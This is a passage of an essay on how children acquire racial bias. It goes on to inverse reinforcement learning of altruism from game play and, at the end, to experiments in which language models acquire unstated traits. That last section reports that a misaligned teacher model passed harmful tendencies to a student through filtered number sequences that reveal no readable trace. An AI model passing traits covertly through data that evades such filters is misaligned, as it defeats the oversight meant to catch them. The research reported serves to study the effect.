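No minority group reliably rated White children above its own. In the Clarks' study in the 1940s, by contrast, Black children favoured the white dolls. Attitudes may have changed in 80 years, but the tasks also differ. The Clarks' children had to pick a doll, while a child rating photographs can give everyone the top score, and Muñoz and colleagues note that such ratings tend to reveal less bias than forced choices. Indirect measures may reveal more bias than ratings do. Williams and Steele (2017) cite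 studies in which White children from about the age of six showed as much racial bias as adults on child-friendly versions of the Implicit Association Test.

The laboratory effect is easily large enough to account for biases of this size. White children gave 56 percent of the erasers to their own race when they had the choice, while 62 percent of the children in Skinner's pooled film experiments gave the toy to the warmly treated woman. A short film moved choices further from an even split than everything these White children had learned about race in four to six years. However, the children who saw the film answered immediately and knew nothing else about the two women. In everyday life, a child meets pleasant and unpleasant people from every group she knows, so one scowl is a single experience among many. Almost any influence could produce biases as small as the ones in the table, so the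 size of the film's effect is little evidence that treatment like that shown in the film causes them.

The four measures were also largely unrelated to one another. A child who liked her own group more was no more likely to sit near its members. The only link was a weak one between the erasers and the question about who was in charge, probably because both were forced choices. Racial bias may not yet be a single thing at this age, or each score may be too noisy to correlate with anything, since it comes from a few answers by a four-year-old. In both cases, a study that traces one of these measures to some influence may explain little about the others.

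### Parents and their children

If children learn bias by watching adults, they should resemble the adults they watch most. Degner and Dalege (2013), in *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?*, pooled 131 studies of more than 45,000 parent–child pairs and found a medium-sized correlation between parents' and children's attitudes towards other groups. A medium correlation is conventionally about .3, so parents' attitudes would statistically account for about 9 percent (.3 squared) of the differences in children's attitudes.

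The correlation depended partly on how researchers measured the parents' attitudes. Some asked the parents for their views, while others asked the children what their parents thought. A child who dislikes a group may assume that her mother does too, which would produce a correlation even if her mother had no such view.

*The Transmission of Racial Attitudes Within the Family* (Castelli, Zogmaister and Tomelleri, 2009) found that White parents' stated racial attitudes did not predict the responses of their three- to six-year-old children. Mothers' implicit attitudes did, but fathers' did not. This pattern would make sense if mothers' manner reveals attitudes that they don't state, and if young children spend more time with their mothers. But a link between an indirect measure of a mother's attitude and her child's answers doesn't show which of her behaviors, if any, influenced the child. Finding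 a significant link for mothers but not for fathers also doesn't establish that the two links differ.

Later studies found similar links. In *A Chip Off the Old Block*, Pirchio, Passiatore and colleagues (2018) studied families in the Rome region with children aged three to nine, and found that parents' subtle prejudice predicted their children's implicit prejudice. *ASU study* (ASU News, 2023) reports that White parents' implicit racial biases predicted how generous their children were. Tracy Spinrad, who directed the project, said that young White children are "clearly picking up on" their parents' attitudes, but a correlation alone can't establish that. In a dissertation from the same university, Gal-Szabo found that parents' implicit preference for White people predicted whether their children preferred to include White children over Black ones, but only among the younger children. Parents'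 "colour-blind" racial attitudes also predicted this preference.

Parents and children can resemble each other for reasons that have nothing to do with watching. They share genes, which might affect something as general as wariness of strangers. They also live in the same neighbourhood and hear many of the same opinions. Suppose that the local climate of opinion correlates at .55 with a mother's attitude and at .55 with her child's. The two attitudes will then correlate at

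.55 × .55 ≈ .30,

even if neither person has ever influenced the other.

There is some evidence that surroundings matter. Muñoz and colleagues found that children in counties with more people of other races favoured their own group less when they gave out erasers. The correlation was only about .10 to .15, so by the same multiplication, this shared influence could not produce a parent–child correlation above .15. A child's street or school may matter more than the county.

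Children can also influence their parents' biases. *The Family Transmission of Ethnic Prejudice* (Zagrean, Barni and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 articles about adolescents and found moderate transmission in both directions. Frequent, positive contact with peers of other ethnicities weakened the parents' influence. A four-year-old is less likely than an adolescent to argue her mother out of a prejudice, but her choice of friends may determine which other parents her mother meets.

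Parents also talk, and a mother whose face reveals her prejudice may also reveal it in conversation. *Who's to blame?*, a Dutch study of mothers and children, points out that little is known about which everyday practices pass prejudice on. White parents in the United States typically avoid discussing race with their children, according to Scott, Ash and colleagues (2023). In those families, what parents say about race is less likely to explain a child's bias, although the child may still hear plenty about race from other people. Correlations between parents' and children's test scores can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing, or the effects of nonverbal behavior from those of talk. Studies of adopted children could help with the first problem, and recordings of families meeting strangers could help with the second.

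How much children learn by watching may depend on the community they grow up in. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 66 adults in two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers regularly work together and share food. Asked how they had learned to share within their own group and with the other, the Bandongo mostly described instruction, while the BaYaka mostly described observation and imitation. The study was about sharing norms rather than prejudice. The interviews also probably understate how much both groups learned by watching, because people remember what they were told more easily than what they picked up by observation.

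### What children can see at preschool

Nonverbal signals can explain children's everyday biases only if adults produce them where children can see. In *Do Early Educators' Implicit Biases Regarding Sex and Race Relate to Behavior*, Gilliam, Maupin and colleagues (2016) looked for one such signal in the gaze of preschool educators. They recruited 135 people at a conference. Their final sample was 117, because three people withdrew or missed the debriefing and a software fault destroyed the eye-tracking data of 15 more.

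The educators watched six minutes of film showing four preschoolers: a Black boy, a Black girl, a White boy and a White girl. The researchers asked them to press a key whenever they saw behaviour that could become a problem, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The film showed no such behaviour, because the children were actors following directions.

The educators looked longer at the Black children, and especially at the Black boy. Afterwards, the researchers asked which child had needed the most attention. Forty-two percent named the Black boy, 34 percent the White boy, 13 percent the White girl and 10 percent the Black girl. Their answers divided mainly by the children's sex, rather than by race as their gaze had. Meltzoff and Gilliam write that the gaze result held regardless of the educator's race. Black educators looked at the Black boy even more than White educators did,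 which makes simple hostility a less likely explanation.

The main weakness of the study is that a single child represented each combination of race and sex. If the Black boy happened to fidget more than the others, people would have watched him whatever his race. The researchers filmed from different angles to vary where each child appeared on the screen, but this didn't control for how the children moved. The bias in gaze also wasn't clearly matched by a bias in the educators' decisions. In a second task, they read about a disruptive child called DeShawn, Jake, Latoya or Emily. The name made no difference to whether they recommended suspension or expulsion, and they tended to rate the behaviour as more severe when the name suggested a White child (p = .068). Gilliam and colleagues suggest that teachers may expect worse behaviour from Black children and so judge it by a lower standard.

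Meltzoff and Gilliam argue that the other children in a classroom form biases by watching the teacher watch Black boys. No children watched the educators in this study, so it supports only the claim that there may be a signal for children to notice. A long look also doesn't clearly show disapproval, so a four-year-old could take it to mean that the boy is naughty, that the teacher likes him or that he is doing something interesting. If attention raises value, as Schultner and colleagues suggested, his classmates might even come to like him more.

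Preschoolers can also see much less subtle signals, such as which classmates get sent home. American preschools expel about 250 children a day, and a disproportionate number of them are Black, according to Zulauf-McCurdy, Brooks and Meltzoff (2025). Meltzoff and Gilliam cite government figures from 2016 in which Black children made up 19 percent of preschoolers but received 47 percent of suspensions.

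Children can also see which adults do which jobs. Assistant teachers are more likely than lead teachers to be people of colour, by 41 to 35 percent in centres and by 66 to 30 percent in home-based programmes, and they do more of the cleaning and setting up. A child who noticed this pattern might conclude that White adults are in charge. Muñoz's fourth task tested for nearly this belief, and the results showed only slight evidence of it. Asian children more often picked the White adult over the Asian one as the boss, and White children picked Asian adults less often than White or Latine ones, but Black and Latine children showed no reliable pattern. If four- to six-year-olds do notice who does which jobs, most don't yet seem to use it to decide who is the boss.

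### Favouring a group for no reason

Children also favour groups that they have never seen anyone treat well or badly. In the minimal group effect, people prefer a group because an experimenter has put them in it. Yarrow Dunham, Andrew Baron and Susan Carey showed this in young children in 2011, using groups that differed only in T-shirt colour. Straka, Jordan and colleagues (2025) review research on such groups in *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race children*. This research has found that children remember more good things about their own group and interpret ambiguous encounters in its favour. The favouritism persists even when the experimenter makes it obvious that the groups are arbitrary.

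Straka and colleagues tested 716 children from the same five-city project as Muñoz's. Each child drew an orange or green token from a bag, put on a sticker and wristband of that colour, and rated cartoon children from both colour groups on the six-face scale. On average, they rated their own colour group 0.31 points higher (d = 0.22). They preferred their own race by 0.13 points on the same scale (d = 0.13).

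Being assigned to a colour group by a token from a bag therefore had more effect than race did. The comparison somewhat favours the colour groups, because two colours contrast more sharply than four racial groups, and a child who has just put on a wristband may guess that the colours are supposed to matter. The effect of arbitrary groups is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Straka and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with racially diverse children and pictures that found no effect on liking, although the children expected more reciprocity from their own group.

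The children who most favoured their own colour did not also most favour their own race (p = .801), which they should have done if racial bias were just this general favouritism applied to race. Straka and colleagues take this to suggest that racial bias comes from other sources, such as concerns about status, experience with other groups or messages about race. They may be right, but each score is a difference between averages of a few ratings, so the scores are noisy and could hide a weak link. Muñoz's tasks barely correlated with one another either, even though all of them were about race.

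A better reason to doubt that group favouritism explains everything is that it predicts the wrong result in some places. Muñoz and colleagues cite a study in rural Uganda in which Black children preferred to play with a White child over a Black one. These children had presumably learned, from watching adults or in some other way, which group has more money and power.

Favouritism in minimal groups can't explain Skinner's results, because the children belonged to neither of the groups in the film. A child can also prefer her own team without having watched anyone scowl. The two processes could easily work together, with adults showing the child which differences make a group and the child favouring her own.

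### What adults say about groups

Adults can convey that idea without saying anything hostile. Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek (2012) showed four-year-olds a picture book about invented people called Zarpies. Some children heard generic statements, which describe a whole kind, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs". Others heard the same fact about one individual, such as "this Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". The generic statements made children more likely to believe that Zarpies are a distinct kind of person with a shared underlying nature. In another experiment, the researchers led some parents to believe this about Zarpies, and those parents used more generic statements when they discussed Zarpies with their children.

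A parent can therefore pass a belief to a child through the form of a sentence, without stating it. This learning is implicit even though it relies on words. Believing that a group is a distinct kind would make it easier to blame everyone in the group for what one member did, though it is not the same as disliking the group.

Openly hostile remarks seem to affect older children more, since those in the video-call study had little or no effect on four- and five-year-olds. Yet some children in Muñoz's study already showed a racial bias at about those ages. If the video-call result holds up, overheard hostility is a poor explanation for the earliest biases. It could still strengthen them later, and children's ratings in Muñoz's study did become more biased with age. Children also hear such remarks more often in everyday life than in experiments, and often from a parent with an expressive face.

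Comments about resemblance may have more influence on young children. In 2022, Ashley Jordan and Karen Wynn reported that messages from adults can lead children to prefer others who resemble themselves. Citing this work, Straka and colleagues suggest that children may begin with a general idea that their own group is better, but apply it only to differences that other people have made noticeable. If so, even a friendly remark such as "look, she has hair just like yours" might lead a child to see people with similar hair as their own group, without any mention of another group. Parents who never discuss race may still make remarks like this.

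### What infants bring

Some psychologists think that babies judge others by how they treat third parties, long before anyone could have taught them to. In an experiment published in 2007, infants watched a character struggle up a hill while a helper pushed it up or a hinderer pushed it down. Nearly all the infants then reached for the helper.

Lucca and colleagues (2024), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated this experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants aged about five to ten months and included 567 of them in the analysis. Of these, 49.34 percent preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object instead, 55.85 percent preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. With a sample this large, the researchers would very probably have detected a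 preference close in size to the original.

A related task has not replicated much better. In the original 2011 version, a puppet tried to open a box containing a toy while a second puppet helped and a third got in the way, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?*, ran the task with infants in Norway and Java. An online atlas of replications, in its entry for *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, reports that 58 percent of the 24 Norwegian infants and 57 percent of the 30 Javanese infants preferred the helper. The combined result, 31 of 54, is compatible with chance or a modest preference, but would be surprising if the true figure were 75 percent. In an earlier meta-analysis, Margoni and Surian found an overall preference for helpful characters, but the effects were larger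 in the original team's studies than in those from other laboratories. They also warned that negative results may have gone unpublished.

These failures weaken the case for learning by watching less than one might expect. A baby who disliked anyone who treats others badly would turn against the scowling actor in Skinner's film, much as the Polish children turned against the cold man, but would have no reason to turn against the woman being scowled at. An inborn taste for helpers would therefore hinder the spread of bias, if anything.

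Other early preferences are more relevant. Lew-Levy and colleagues cite experiments in which German 14-month-olds were more likely to imitate people who spoke their own language, and American two-and-a-half-year-olds were more likely to share toys with native speakers of their language. Few children that young can have seen many adults treat foreigners coldly, so familiarity alone may explain these preferences. It may also explain why three-month-olds prefer faces of their own race. That preference takes experience to develop, but presumably doesn't require exposure to anyone's bias.

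## An AI agent that inferred altruism from watching people play

Andrew Meltzoff, who worked on the preschool film experiments, has also helped to train an AI system. According to the University of Washington (2025), he wondered whether such a system could learn a culture's values as a child does, by observing and interacting with people. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting experiment in *Culturally-attuned AI*, which first circulated in 2023 as *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*. They write that their approach "seeks to emulate the way a human child absorbs values and norms implicitly".

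The agent learned about altruism, meaning a willingness to give something up to benefit others. Altruism isn't a social bias, and the agent learned only how much a group of people tends to help, not whom they prefer to help. The experiment therefore tests whether a machine can pick up a value by watching, but it provides little evidence about prejudice.

### The cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 American adults online; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The participants played a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooking under time pressure. To earn ten points, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl with the soup and delivers it. Two chefs work on separate sides of the kitchen, and the one on the right has to walk much further for onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides,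 but this takes time she could spend on her own soup.

Each person played three one-minute rounds, the first and third on the left and the second on the right. The other chef was a computer program, though the players didn't know this. When the program played on the right, it signaled for help with an exclamation mark whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, the program gave onions to half of the players and none to the rest.

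In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (SD = 0.28) and White players shared 0.14 (SD = 0.21), or about one onion for every four soups compared with one for every seven. The difference is statistically significant (p < .001) but modest. It is about 0.4 standard deviations, and group membership explains about 4 percent of the variation between players. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average, so many players must have shared little or nothing while a few shared a lot. By the third round, the groups no longer differed significantly.

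The measure also mixes generosity with speed. If two players each pass one onion, but the first delivers four soups and the second delivers two, the first scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.5.

Gender complicates the comparison further. Men shared more than women, and 48 percent of the Latino players were men, compared with 22 percent of the White players. Oliveira and colleagues checked that the difference between the groups remained after controlling for gender, but they trained the agents on the unadjusted recordings. They describe the gender effect as double the size of the group effect. If this means a gap of 0.2 onions per soup, the extra men alone would produce a difference of

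0.26 × 0.2 ≈ 0.05,

which is half of the difference between the groups. What the agents learned as culture may therefore be partly gender.

Players who received onions in the second round shared about twice as many in the third round as in the first (p < .0001), while the others hardly changed (p = .44). One minute of being helped therefore changed how much people shared by a factor at least as large as the difference between the groups. The agents could not learn this effect because Oliveira and colleagues trained them only on the first round and gave them no way to represent whether anyone had helped them before.

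### From recorded moves to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out early algorithms for this in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

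Oliveira and colleagues first cut the recordings into short traces. Each trace starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when she drops it in her pot or on the bridge. This produced 2,958 traces, 476 of which ended at the bridge. They sorted the traces into a Latino set and a White set. They also made one set with only sharing and another with only cooking, to train two extreme agents for comparison.

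They then described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, called features. Some give the chef's position relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge. Others record which way she is facing, whether an onion is on the bridge, whether her pot contains onions, and whether each chef is holding an onion. The reward function is a small neural network that turns these numbers into a single score.

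At first the scores are arbitrary. A reinforcement learning program finds behaviour that earns a high total under the current scores, and the algorithm compares this behaviour with the human traces. For each situation s, it calculates

correction = μ(s) − E[μₙ(s)],

where μ(s) is how often people were in that situation and E[μₙ(s)] is how often the agent would be in it under the nth version of the reward function. Suppose that there is an onion on the bridge in 10 percent of the human moments but only 4 percent of the agent's. The correction is then +0.06, and the algorithm adjusts the network to give that situation a higher score. The agent learns to play again with the new scores, and the cycle repeats until it behaves much like the people did.

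The algorithm needs no concept of kindness, because all it compares is frequencies. This resembles statistical learning, but the two differ in an important way. A tally records what people do, whereas this method looks for scores that would lead a planning agent to do the same. It therefore needs an assumption about how people plan. The version that Oliveira and colleagues used, called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that people choose a course of action with a probability that rises with its total reward:

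P(course of action) ∝ exp(total reward).

If one action is worth one unit more than another, people should choose it about 2.7 times as often. They can make mistakes, but mistakes that lose a lot of value should be rare.

### How altruistic the agents were

To compare the agents, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward along a sharing route / average reward along a cooking route.

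They first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1, then averaged them over the steps of each route. If a reward function averages 0.4 on the way to the bridge and 0.8 on the way to the pot, the ratio is 0.5.

The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking. This is the order one would hope for, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the ratio measures how well the reward function scores sharing, not how many onions an agent passes. Oliveira and colleagues also compare only one reward function per group, so two equally altruistic agents would appear in the expected order half the time by chance. Training several agents on random halves of each group's recordings would show how stable the difference is.

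The reward functions can also be inspected feature by feature. Both groups' functions put a high value on onions in one's own pot. If that value is set to 1, the other chef having an onion is worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 to the White-trained one. That is more than a threefold difference, although Latino players shared only 1.7 times as much as White players. The ratios can differ because rewards needn't be proportional to behaviour, so the reward values shouldn't be read as amounts of kindness.

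### Six new kitchens and a game about money

Oliveira and colleagues argue that a reward function can transfer to new situations where copied actions cannot. If somebody moves the bridge, an agent that values the other chef having an onion can work out a new route, while one that has only memorised "two steps left, then drop the onion" cannot.

They tested this with six new layouts. In three of them, sharing took fewer steps than cooking. In two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. Without further training, the Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in every layout. But all six comparisons use the same two reward functions, so they aren't six independent confirmations. No people played in the new layouts either, so we don't know whether Latino and White players would have differed there in the same way.

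The argument about copying is sound in principle, but the experiment did not include an agent that copies. The features also blur the distinction, because one of them records whether the chef is on the shortest path from her starting position to the stove with an onion in hand, which describes a route more than a goal.

In the more ambitious test, which used a different game, an agent starts with 5 units of money and another player starts with 2. Both lose 1 or 2 units at every step and are paid occasionally, the agent much more than the other player. At each step, the agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Oliveira and colleagues rewarded the agent for having money (1) and for the other player having money (0.27 or 0.08, values taken from the cooking game), and penalized running out. The agent given 0.27 donated more than the one given 0.08.

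It could hardly have done otherwise. Call the total reward that an agent expects from its own finances A, and the total time that it expects the other player to have money B. Each agent picks the strategy with the highest A + wB, where w is 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent (L) and 0.08 for the White-trained one (W). Neither agent would do better with the other's strategy, so

A(L) + 0.27B(L) ≥ A(W) + 0.27B(W),

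A(W) + 0.08B(W) ≥ A(L) + 0.08B(L).

Adding these and cancelling gives

0.19 × [B(L) − B(W)] ≥ 0.

An agent with a larger w must therefore keep the other player at least as well supplied as an agent with a smaller w would, whatever the rest of the game looks like. The agent brought only one number from the kitchen game. Oliveira and colleagues say they made the link from "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand. The agent didn't do the hard part of the generalisation, which is recognising that an onion in one game is like money in another.

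Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They studied two groups, one kind of behaviour and a low-stakes game, since players earned the same fee however many soups they delivered. They did not ask what the players believed or intended. They also note that nobody has tested whether Latino and White people differ in the donation game, and that if they don't, the agent is culturally misaligned. They cite a study in which Maasai men played an economic game differently once the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, which suggests that even in people, a tendency learned in one game may not carry over to another. In a University of Washington (2025) press release, senior author Rajesh Rao is more optimistic and expects the approach to scale with more data about each culture.

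### How far this resembles a child

*Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff, 2020), a study of toddlers, partly inspired the work. A stranger dropped pieces of fruit, apparently by accident, and tried unsuccessfully to reach them. Of the 48 19-month-olds who saw this, 23 gave him a piece. When he deliberately threw the fruit down and didn't reach for it, only 1 of 48 did. In one of the study's two experiments, the toddlers arrived just before a meal or snack, and 9 of 24 still gave fruit away.

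I-LABS's *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* says that toddlers from Latino and Asian households were more prone to altruism, and quotes Meltzoff's explanation that parents model sharing and caring. Barragan and colleagues did find a difference by background, but they urge caution because their sample was small and they had no information about income or education. They also didn't observe the parents, and suggest recording families at home in future. We still don't know whether these toddlers learned to share by watching their parents, so the human half of the comparison is also a hypothesis.

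The toddlers worked out from a man's reaching that he wanted the fruit. The AI agent never had to do this, because Oliveira and colleagues gave it features that already picked out what matters in the kitchen, including whether the other chef had an onion. Children have no such list of features, and although Skinner's experimenters helped the preschoolers generalise by naming the groups, the children still had to recognise warmth and coldness for themselves.

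The agent also learned from a group average. If half of a community always shares and the other half never does, an agent that matches their combined behaviour will share about half the time, which nobody in the community does. A child learns from particular people, such as a generous grandmother and a stingy uncle, and may prefer to be like one of them. She also has a reason to fit in, because other people may praise her for sharing or scold her for refusing, and three-year-olds already object when somebody breaks what they take to be a rule. The agent gains nothing from fitting in with Latino or White players.

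The biggest difference is how the value becomes the learner's own. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates what other people want, and Oliveira and colleagues then installed that estimate as the agent's own reward function. In a child, this second step is what needs explaining, because she can know that her mother dislikes the neighbour and still like him. Value shaping would explain more directly how she comes to dislike him too, since it doesn't involve estimating what other people want.

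Children therefore do something like inverse reinforcement learning when they work out what somebody else wants. When they come to want the same thing themselves, the process resembles inverse reinforcement learning mainly in its outcome. The method would also need changes before it could model social bias, because its reward function has a single entry for "the other chef" and cannot represent a person who helps one kind of chef and ignores another. Oliveira and colleagues warn that agents trained this way could pick up a community's prejudices, and suggest filters on what the agents learn and do.

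### Why an onion kept is hard to interpret

Suppose a player gets a call for help but puts the onion in her own pot. This could be because she cares only about her own score, because she wants to help but panics as time runs out, or because she doesn't know what the exclamation mark means.

Some players may well not have understood at first that they could pass onions to each other. Before starting, they had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver soup, but Oliveira and colleagues do not list passing an onion as a required skill. The players who later doubled their sharing had just spent a minute receiving onions over the bridge. They may have shared more because they felt grateful, or because they had learned that onions could be passed that way.

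Ng and Russell called a version of this problem "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, any behaviour is as good as any other. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less trivial family. Take the true reward r for doing a in situation s, choose any function h that assigns a number to each situation, and define

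r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s),

where β says how much the person values the future compared with the present. This amounts to paying a chef a bonus when she reaches a place and taking it back when she leaves. The bonuses cancel out over time, so she behaves exactly as before. But r′ attaches each bonus to the action that used to lead to that place. If the same action now leads somewhere else, the bonuses no longer cancel, and r and r′ can predict different behaviour.

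This is a problem for the claim that reward functions transfer, because a function can fit the old kitchen perfectly and still be wrong about the new one. In a simpler example with invented numbers, two chefs choose between the bridge and the pot by subtracting a penalty for walking from the value of the result. The pot is four steps away in both kitchens, but the bridge is two steps away in the old kitchen and five in the new one.

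| | Generous chef | Lazy chef |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sharing | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Value of cooking | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost of each step | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Old kitchen: sharing against cooking | 1.10 against 0.80, shares | 0.30 against 0.20, shares |
| New kitchen: sharing against cooking | 0.95 against 0.80, shares | −0.30 against 0.20, cooks |

These chefs make the same choice in the old kitchen, but an observer who also watched them in the new one could tell them apart. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that behavior in two sufficiently different environments can identify a reward function up to a constant. Oliveira and colleagues could therefore reduce the ambiguity by having people play in their six new layouts as well.

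Watching people play in more kitchens would not resolve every kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The player who keeps her onion might want points and plan well, or she might want to help and plan so badly that she always does the opposite. If (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does a pair in which she wants the opposite of R and her planner gets it backwards.

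Armstrong and Mindermann show that the second story is barely more complicated than the first, since reversing both parts takes only a short extra instruction. An observer therefore cannot reject it for being needlessly complicated. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as the theory that she wants nothing and happens to act this way. A realistic account of a person is long because it has to list her many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and cannot get these from behaviour alone.

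The proof that a person's goals and their exact opposite are about equally simple is convincing. The claim that the realistic account is much more complicated than the absurd ones rests on an informal argument, as the paper acknowledges. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the problem is how to interpret behaviour, not how to predict it. An AI system that only has to predict people may never need to solve this problem, but one that is supposed to help them does, because it has to know which of their actions were mistakes.

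Inverse reinforcement learning can still be very useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a model of drivers' preferences for Google Maps, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. The method's usual assumptions are fairly safe in this case because drivers mostly know what they are doing and roads rarely change.

### Recent attempts to narrow the choice

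First-time players of a cooking game are a harder case because they are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a learner. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice eventually shrinks to zero, the observer can identify good choices but cannot reliably recover how much the learner values each option. Recovering those values requires a stronger assumption, for instance that the learner's own estimates approach the truth and that she chooses better options more often according to a specific formula. Oliveira and colleagues inferred values of this kind, 0.27 and 0.08, from people's first minute of play.

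*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. If White players were slower to understand the bridge, the algorithm would infer that they cared less about the other chef.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate what a person wants for herself from how much she cares about others. With two people, they write the first person's reward as

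R₁ = r₁ + λr₂,

where r₁ and r₂ are what each wants for themselves and λ is the first person's altruism. A λ of 0 means that she ignores the other person, and a negative λ means that she wants to thwart them. They prove that seeing each person in two sufficiently different groups is enough to recover λ exactly. Someone who simply enjoys putting onions on bridges will do so with any partner, while someone who cares about her partner will adapt to what that partner wants.

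They tested the method in an Overcooked-like kitchen where three simulated chefs, all slightly antisocial, worked in pairs. An AI partner then used the inferred rewards to act with any chosen level of altruism. Lower numbers in the table are better.

| Method | Error in altruism | Error in chefs' own rewards | Error in imitating the ideal partner | Error in how well the other chef did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
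| New method, three pairs observed | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| New method, one pair observed | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Copying the chefs' behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

The last two rows bear on the argument that inferring rewards works better than copying. With only one pair to learn from, the AI partner imitated the ideal partner less well when it used inferred rewards than when it simply copied, though the other chef still did better. An older method for inferring rewards had a more worrying fault. When Villin and Dimitrakakis turned up its altruism, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse, because the AI partner was helping with things the chef didn't want.

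These chefs were simulations that behaved much as the theory assumes, so the results may not hold for people. The model also assumes that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone, which leaves out social bias, where a person's λ differs between targets.

### What children use to narrow it

Children face the same ambiguity yet still infer what people want, so they must bring their own assumptions. One is that people don't waste effort. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* reviews evidence that ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it, such as how steep a hill they will climb. By this reasoning, a chef who crosses the whole kitchen to share an onion gives stronger evidence of altruism than one standing next to the bridge.

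Another assumption is about what people want. *Better Together* reports that 14-month-olds expect others to cooperate. A child with this expectation who sees somebody keep an onion has some reason to look for an explanation other than selfishness. Children can also infer the goal of a failed action, as the 18-month-olds with the dumbbell did, but this ability has limits. In *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2015), 12-month-olds watched a character help a circle up a hill or try to help and fail. The infants seemed to expect the circle to prefer its helper only when the help had succeeded. According to *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility*, it is also unclear how children recognise helping.

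Children also have more evidence. They can see whether somebody looks sorry to refuse, and an older child can ask why she kept the onion. Oliveira and colleagues' traces contain no faces or voices, and the researchers removed the moments when the player stood still. This made the recordings more compact but discarded hesitation, which children can use to work out what an adult expects.

The assumptions that help children can also mislead them. A child may decide, for instance, that a stranger must have deserved a scowl. Inverse reinforcement learning is less prone to this error because it explains behaviour by the actor's own rewards. An agent that used it to learn from Skinner's film would infer that the actors prefer one woman to the other, but would have no basis for rating the woman they scowled at any lower. If the agent adopted the actors' reward function, however, it would still treat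 her coldly.

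## Training experiments in which language models acquire traits nobody stated

Oliveira and colleagues decided in advance that their cooking agent would learn about altruism and chose features that would reveal it. A language model has no such list of features, and fine-tuning can give it traits that no training example mentions. Researchers have produced such traits deliberately so that they know exactly what the learner received, much as Skinner did by staging her films.

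### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, began with two copies of one language model. They gave the first copy, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on the rest. The student was never given the instruction, and its fine-tuning data didn't mention any animals. When the researchers asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl much more often than it had before fine-tuning.

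A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. Teachers that wrote code or worked through maths problems also passed on traits. So did a misaligned teacher, one that tends to give harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

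The numbers probably contained no readable hint of owls that the filter missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to detect the trait, and neither approach worked reliably. Stronger evidence is that numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students built on the same model but not students built on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hint that any capable reader could find should have affected both. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained them from the same starting point. The Nature article, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to teachers and students whose base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

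### Why the starting point matters

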